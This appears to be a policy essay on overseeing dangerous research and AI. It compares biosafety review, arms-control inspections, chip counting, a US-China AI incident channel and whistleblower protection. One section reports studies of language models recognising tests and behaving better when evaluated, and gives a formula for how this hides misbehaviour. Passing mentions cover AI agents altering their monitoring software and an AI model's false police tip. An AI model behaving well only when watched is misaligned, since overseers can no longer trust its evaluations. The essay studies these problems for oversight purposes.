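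The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and graded the rest by risk. Each university needed a biosafety committee to oversee the work, and grantees had to send NIH the plans for their experiments. From 1978 the committees had to include members from outside the institution. NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, as it did with Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission.

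Local politicians also wanted a say. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the night the guidelines came out, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. A review board of residents questioned scientists twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city passed its own ordinance, which went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and inspections. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, so local oversight evidently did not drive the industry away.

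The main gap in the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA was private industry, because companies that took no NIH money had no duty to follow them. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, began in 1976. Bills to bind everyone, including companies, failed in Congress. NIH then offered companies voluntary review and promised to protect their trade secrets. Many took part, probably because they wanted to avoid a law and would need FDA approval for their drugs anyway.

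The feared organisms never appeared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, so there is no proof that the guidelines prevented a disaster. But they did let institutions and the government learn what researchers were planning, which a review of finished papers cannot do.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September, and the teams sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

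The government did not ask its biosecurity advisory board to review the work until then. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. But no system existed for giving the full details to researchers and health officials who needed them, and many people had already read the manuscripts. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

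The viruses already existed by the time the board saw the manuscripts. NIH had paid for the experiments, so officials could have questioned them years earlier, when the teams applied for funding. That March, the US government told its agencies to review funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for this kind of risk, and to watch for it while projects were under way.

| Arrangement | Who must submit work | When reviewers see it | What they can do |
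|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Nobody, but journals cooperated | Before publication | Ask authors to wait |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Nobody | When officials happen to hear of it | Go to court or prosecute |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Anyone seeking a US patent | After filing | Order secrecy |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Institutions with NIH funding | Before the experiment | Set conditions or cut funding |
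| Cryptography review, 1981 | Nobody | While a journal considers the paper | Ask for changes |
| H5N1 review, 2011 | Nobody | After the experiment | Advise |

### AI results that nobody publishes

Reviewers in 1939 could wait for physicists to submit papers because physicists wanted to publish, but an AI company may never write a paper about what it discovers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company built the training data, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. A company might discover a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model and use it for a year before officials heard about it.

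None of the older ways of obtaining a result works well for frontier AI. AI companies can post papers on their own websites without going through an editor like *Physical Review*'s. They can keep methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Most of their money comes from customers and investors, so the government lacks the leverage that NIH gets from its grants.

The biosafety committees offer the most useful precedent, because they reviewed research plans. A law could require each frontier developer to register certain kinds of experiment in advance with a committee that included outsiders, and to send a copy of each registration to CAISI. The list might include training a model to design viruses, or letting agents change the software that monitors them. It would have to be short, since a company may run thousands of small training experiments in a month. Registration would also miss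 any abilities that a model acquired unexpectedly.

A clause from the cryptography dispute could cover some of those surprises. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told a grant recipient to notify it immediately of any result that might need classification, and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The waiting period would not affect a company that never planned to publish, but the duty to notify would give the government information it does not have now. Officials would need to define which results trigger that duty, because McMillan and Abelson would have reported nothing under a rule that asked them to judge the danger of element 93 themselves.

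### Should governments classify AI methods?

Some people want governments to go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American companies were letting China take their most important algorithmic secrets and needed security close to the government's. Later that year, the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of mathematics, as the government had once classified areas of physics.

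Stopping an AI company from publishing its own discoveries would probably take a new law. The US president's ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers only patent applications. A statute modelled on the Restricted Data rules could cover a company's own discoveries, but it would raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open.

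The best argument for classification is that better methods can cancel out controls on chips. What a developer can do depends roughly on its *effective compute*,

E = A × C

where C is the computation it can afford and A is how efficiently it uses it. Suppose export controls leave a rival with a quarter of the leading company's computation. If somebody publishes a method that makes training four times as efficient, the rival can reach what the leader could do before. Only a few companies have enough computation to discover some of these methods, so the number of groups that must stay quiet may be closer to five than to fifty. The carbon measurement also shows that withholding one unexpected number can send an adversary in the wrong direction.

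However, other developers may quickly find the same method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method along with a model that performed about as well on many tests. Engineers also move between companies. And if a secrecy law required security clearances, companies could lose many of their foreign researchers. The order against Claude Fable 5 already created this problem on a small scale.

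Classification would also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Assessors such as METR and Apollo would need clearances, and officials could remove findings from their reports that the company itself had no power to remove. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the government used nuclear secrecy against its critics after the war, sometimes denying their lawyers access to information they needed. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The German error about carbon lasted partly because no outsider could correct it, and an error in a classified method for controlling AI agents could last just as long.

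The case against restricting publication is stronger for general training methods, which many groups are pursuing and safety researchers also need, than for a narrow result with few peaceful uses, such as a recipe for making a model good at designing pathogens. For such narrow results, the government could follow the cryptography agreement by giving reasons for each restriction and letting an independent panel hear appeals, but here the company would have to comply with the panel's decision. Each order should lapse after a fixed period unless officials can show that the method has not already appeared elsewhere.

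## Declarations and inspections between states

A government can make its own scientists register an experiment, but it has no such power over a laboratory abroad. Since the 1970s, states have tried to solve this problem with treaties. Each member declares what it has, international inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, and satellite images, trade records and tips help them judge whether the state left anything out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, calls a declaration *correct* if everything on it is as stated and *complete* if nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness fairly well, but completeness is much harder to check because they have to look for things the state hasn't declared.

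### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium because a state would have to enrich it further to make a bomb.

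The process has six steps:

1. **Declaration.** The state lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility that holds it.
2. **Accounts.** Operators record everything that enters or leaves, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits. The traditional metal seal has random scratches inside, which the agency photographs beforehand and compares when the seal comes back.
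4. **Inspection.** Operators take stock, usually once a year. Inspectors count the items, pick some at random and measure their radiation, or send samples to a laboratory near Vienna.
5. **Balance.** Inspectors work out how much material is missing.
6. **Conclusion.** The agency reports its finding for each state to its Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

The balance in step 5 is

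M = B + I − O − E

where B is the material at the start of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is what inspectors and operators found at the end. At an ordinary power plant, fuel comes in numbered assemblies, so M should be exactly zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids it rarely is. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1% in measuring it is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant, where inspectors could not measure it precisely. Inspectors at such plants draw up balances more often and rely more on cameras and instruments.

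They don't have to check every item. If a share f of a large set is false, and inspectors check n items at random, the chance that they find at least one false item is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the items in a set don't match a state's declaration, inspectors who check 45 items at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one mismatch, whether the set contains 10,000 items or a million. If only 1% don't match, inspectors need about 230 checks for the same chance.

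The chance of catching a cheat therefore depends on how many items the cheat has to falsify. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans of plutonium. If each holds 100 grams, a state has to empty 80 cans to get 8 kg, and 28 random checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If each holds 2 kg, the state has to empty only four, and inspectors have to check about 440 cans for the same chance. The formula above gives a higher number because it ignores that inspectors never check the same can twice. These numbers assume that a check always exposes a false item. If checks expose false items only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many.

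### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, about twice a year to check the uranium fuel for its research reactors. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all the fuel in place.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council let the agency inspect anywhere in the country. With help from American intelligence and a defector, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent years secretly trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited. Iraq's method used giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method as inefficient after the Second World War, so few people were looking for it. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying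 the equipment away.

Even checking every declared item would not have exposed these sites, because none of the items was false and f was therefore zero. Routine inspection still gave the declared fuel some protection. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to turn that fuel into a bomb, but it needed to finish before inspectors noticed, and the war ended the attempt.

The IAEA already had the right to ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, and it used this right in North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold hidden waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors into either site and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The inspectors had detected a false declaration,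 but they had no power to enter the sites without permission and could not find out how much plutonium was undeclared.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other buildings at nuclear sites and some places beyond them, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to check for tiny particles left by enrichment or reprocessing.

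About 140 states have a protocol in force. If the evidence is good enough, the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, not just the material it declared. The agency has recently drawn this conclusion for a little over 70 states, so it does not simply accept what states declare.

Iran's case shows that these methods can work well but depend on consent. In 2003, inspectors swabbed a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting them in, and still found particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's account. But Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was, or roughly ten significant quantities.

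### Chemical weapons: industry helped to write the rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections of private factories. Many of the chemicals involved have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

Chemical companies were involved while governments were still negotiating the ban on chemical weapons. In 1989, officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss how the ban could work. From 1988, more than a dozen governments also ran trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries, and learned how long a visit took, which records inspectors needed and where trade secrets were at risk. British officials ran trial inspections at military sites too. After these trials, negotiators could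 address specific problems instead of a general fear of inspectors.

The industry also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. It did not want the public to associate it with poison gas, and the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The main American trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not ratify it.

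Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they have, as well as plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic. Its inspectors also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

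*Managed access* is an inspection procedure that lets companies hide secrets unrelated to what inspectors are checking. Staff may cover equipment, clear desks, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the site refuses access to something, it has to make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to compare a sample only with a library of substances relevant to the treaty, so it reports whether a nerve agent is present without identifying the company's other ingredients.

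The treaty's stronger tool for undeclared sites is the *challenge inspection*, which any member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Managed access still applies, and the state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site.

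No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused can retaliate with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent. Members did not use the procedure even against Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much, and it has probably weakened after almost 30 years without use.

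### Biological weapons: no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, yet around the same time began building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not send anyone to check, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

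Negotiators began working on an inspection protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, allowed visits to them, and set up investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk.

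Drug companies shared the second concern. A chemical inspector can look for a short list of banned compounds, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. To tell the difference, an inspector may need to know which organism the company uses and how the company grows it, and that information may be its most valuable secret. An inspector's swab could also carry the organism out of the building. The American drug industry's trade association accepted investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits.

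Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. Iraq provides some evidence for this, although the UN inspectors there had much greater powers than the protocol would have given. They learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for all of it, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme. It admitted loading them into weapons only that August, after a senior official defected.

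Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information on laboratories and disease outbreaks every year since 1987, but for most of that time fewer than half of them took part, and nobody verifies what they submit.

| Agreement | What states declare | Routine inspections | Access to undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and facilities | Yes | Special inspection, which North Korea refused |
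| Additional Protocol | The wider nuclear fuel cycle, including some research and equipment | Yes | At short notice, within limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, listed chemicals and certain plants | Yes | Challenge inspection, which no state has requested |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories and outbreaks, without verification | No | None; members can complain to the Security Council |

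### Counting chips

States could count AI chips somewhat as they count nuclear material. Barnett points out that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, that these factories depend on a few suppliers, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could draw up a balance for a country's chips like the one for plutonium. They would start with the chips manufacturers delivered, subtract those that owners had destroyed or exported, and compare the result with the chips they found.

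They would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity. One option is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run within a certain time:

N = T / (p × u × t)

where T is the training compute limit, p is a chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and t is the time available. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days, using Nvidia H100 chips that perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of their peak, N is about 29,000. If a country had ten million such chips, an error of 1% in the count would be 100,000 chips, or more than three significant quantities. Chips have serial numbers and do not stick to the inside of pipes, so the count should be more accurate than that for the chips that owners declare. But the required number of chips, like any compute threshold, would need to fall as training becomes more efficient.

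Iraq's method of hiding a programme would also work with chips. A state could declare most of its chips honestly and hide 29,000 at an undeclared site. Barnett adds that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, or refuse to open military sites that contain them. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s need roughly 40 megawatts. That is enough to attract attention in an empty desert, but it would stand out less near heavy industry, since an aluminium smelter can use more than ten times as much. Computation also leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. The best way to check that a declaration is complete may be to compare what a country bought with what it can account for, which is how Iraq's biological programme was exposed. Smuggled chips would weaken this test, because they may not appear in sales records.

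### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips compute. Governments and companies will not let a rival's inspectors read their models, so researchers have proposed technical forms of managed access. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that a permitted training run could have produced those fingerprints.

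The sampling formula suggests that this could require few checks. If a forbidden run used 29,000 of a million declared chips, f would be 2.9%, and inspectors would need to check about 80 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that was involved. If ten million chips were declared, they would need to check about 800. These figures assume that the records are genuine, which would require chips that their owners cannot tamper with.

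In a 2025 report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the wider options and found six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or properly tested many of the necessary devices.

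Barnett describes a much stricter regime, based on an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would ban training above a compute limit, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes the limit less useful. Inspectors might interview AI researchers regularly about their work. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch chips off and let inspectors from a rival country confirm it. The shutdown would be simple to verify, but the owners would lose everything the chips earn, so they would have to believe that AI was extremely dangerous before they agreed.

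Trained models are much harder to control than chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. OPCW inspectors could confirm that a stockpile of nerve agent was gone by watching a factory burn it, but watching a company delete a model doesn't show whether other copies exist. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement should stop dangerous models from being trained. That conclusion follows if the models are as dangerous as he fears, but governments that only want to know what a rival has built would gain something even from a partial count of its computing power.

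Methods for monitoring models in use are further along commercially, but they also have to work against states. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI after training. A major provider already had the underlying technology in production for 15 of them, but the paper rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The readiness ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The finding about states is still plausible, because a government that controls a data centre can falsify the information that leaves it.

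The experience with chemical weapons suggests that friendly countries could run trial inspections at each other's data centres before any treaty. One team would act as hostile inspectors while the other protected the site's secrets. They would learn how to count chips, which cables would reveal too much to an inspector and how long a site needs to prepare. AI companies should take part, since they own most of the data centres and will probably oppose rules they first see in a finished text. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI offer some practice, although neither company had to worry that the assessors worked for a foreign government.

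### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to declarations or inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that went badly. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

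The Baruch Plan failed for a similar reason. One work that Hatz reviews argues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. China could see a scheme to count chips the same way if the United States continued to restrict which chips China could buy.

Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow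 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI".

The White House announcement set no date for the channel to open, the Greek outlet InfoCom noted, and it left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would share. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is more specific. It requires a member to warn others when a radioactive release may cross a border and could matter for their safety. The warning must cover the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the radioactive material released.

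Experts disagree about where to set the equivalent threshold for AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A harmless break-in at a Chinese website would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give both countries more practice and more warnings, but each American report would also give a rival information about American models and their weaknesses.

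Triolo also points out that both governments first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about an incident it doesn't know about. Companies can also be slow to discover incidents themselves. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That may be difficult. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. General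 advice on how to run a test would be fairly safe to share, but the test itself, or a model's score on it, could show a rival how to build a better cyberweapon or how far ahead the other side is.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), refers more generally to keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would struggle to check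 such a promise, since a weapon that waits for a human's approval may need only a software change to stop waiting.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their officials may be busy with the two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia. The AI talks take place under the same consultation mechanism as the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt them. The incident channel would be less exposed to such disputes if it had its own technical staff, whom Triolo suggests placing in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

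## Whistleblowers and independent detection

Inspectors learned about Iraq's secret weapons programmes from a defector, foreign intelligence and import records, none of which Iraq controlled. Rules that require companies to report failures also need sources that the companies don't control. If all the evidence of a failure is in a firm's own files, the chance that it comes out without the firm reporting it is close to zero.

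### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From the early 1950s DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 3M, which supplied the PFOA, saw eye defects in the offspring of rats that had swallowed it. DuPont then looked at seven babies born to women who had worked with PFOA. Two had eye or facial defects, and blood from one umbilical cord contained PFOA, so the chemical could cross the placenta. Seven births were too few to prove that PFOA caused the defects. In 1984 DuPont also found PFOA in tap water near the plant.

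The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. According to the EPA, DuPont reported neither the cord blood result nor the contaminated water. DuPont maintained that the law had not required it to report them. The company is the first to decide whether its information meets the legal standard, and officials can't dispute that decision if they don't know the information exists.

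The facts came out because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cows were dying after grazing beside a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. DuPont had to give his lawyer, Robert Bilott, more than 110,000 pages of documents. In March 2001, twenty years after the cord blood test, Bilott sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page letter. A later class action funded a study of about 69,000 residents, which found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

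DuPont settled the EPA's case in December 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting liability. The settlement included a $10.25 million fine, which the EPA called the largest administrative penalty in its history. DuPont earned about $2.06 billion that year, so the settlement amounted to 0.8% of its earnings. Private lawsuits cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

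### Volkswagen and the road test

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers drove the cars through cities, over hills and along motorways with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were probably not at fault. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California laboratory.

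That test followed a published driving pattern, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised it from signs such as speed, running time and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator kept testing and found that emissions rose as its engineers repeated one part of the standard test. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

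The university's engineers had no power over Volkswagen, but they had measured its cars without its help, in conditions its programmers had not prepared for. Regulators could then use those results, together with their authority to approve new models, to get an explanation from the company.

### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often recognise tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The concern has grown with newer models. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher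 Dan Selsam, who warned of models' behaviour when they believe nobody is watching that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". But in the same piece, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that current models which cheat on a task are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could read the code and question them, and prosecutors could charge them. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may learn during training to behave well only then, even if nobody intends it. Investigators would have no line of code to find, and possibly nobody to question who knew about the behavior. However, recognizing a test is not by itself evidence of cheating, and models sometimes mistake the real internet for a test, as in the Anthropic break-ins.

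Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary tasks. If it recognises a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, evaluators will see it misbehave at a rate of

(1 − a) × m

A model that misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate halves even though the model is no safer.

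The closest AI equivalent to a road test would be watching the model do ordinary work. Evaluators could buy access through normal customer accounts without telling the developer, and give the model tasks copied from real use. In the usual pre-release tests, the developer knows who is testing and for how long, and the time is often short. KPBS reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. A standard adopted by several evaluators says independent evaluations often need at least 20.

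### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections they counted, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, and auditors for 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices such fraud, accounted for only 7%.

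The study covers only detected frauds, so it can't show who would have found the rest. In later work, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based the estimate on former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, because new auditors and other outsiders examined those companies unusually closely.

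Several weak sources can add up. If employees, journalists and outside testers have independent chances of 10%, 5% and 10% of exposing a failure, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 23%

Employees know the most about wrongdoing at their companies, but they also risk the most by speaking out. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify as having exposed fraud, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can collect part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

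### Rewards from the SEC

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. To qualify, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays 10% to 30% of the money collected. People can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop them from contacting the agency. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one of them.

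Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by the 2010 law with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. They estimated that the federal law reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The data include only detected fraud, but whistleblower rewards would be expected to increase detection, which would tend to make any deterrent effect look smaller than it is.

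Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, 50 of them true, and a quick check keeps 90% of the true tips and 10% of the false ones. The agency then has 45 true tips and 95 false ones to investigate in full, and it has discarded five true ones. Staff who see mostly false tips may also stop expecting real ones. The SEC failed for years to act on good warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud.

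False tips can hurt innocent people too. In January 2011 the carmaker Renault dismissed three executives for allegedly selling secrets, after an inquiry that began with an anonymous letter. Two months later it apologised because the accusations were false. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for rewards, but it can't undo the harm to people who were falsely accused.

### Protection for AI employees

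When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for an end to such agreements and for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve illegal conduct.

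| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | In effect |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | In effect for the AI Act since August 2026 |
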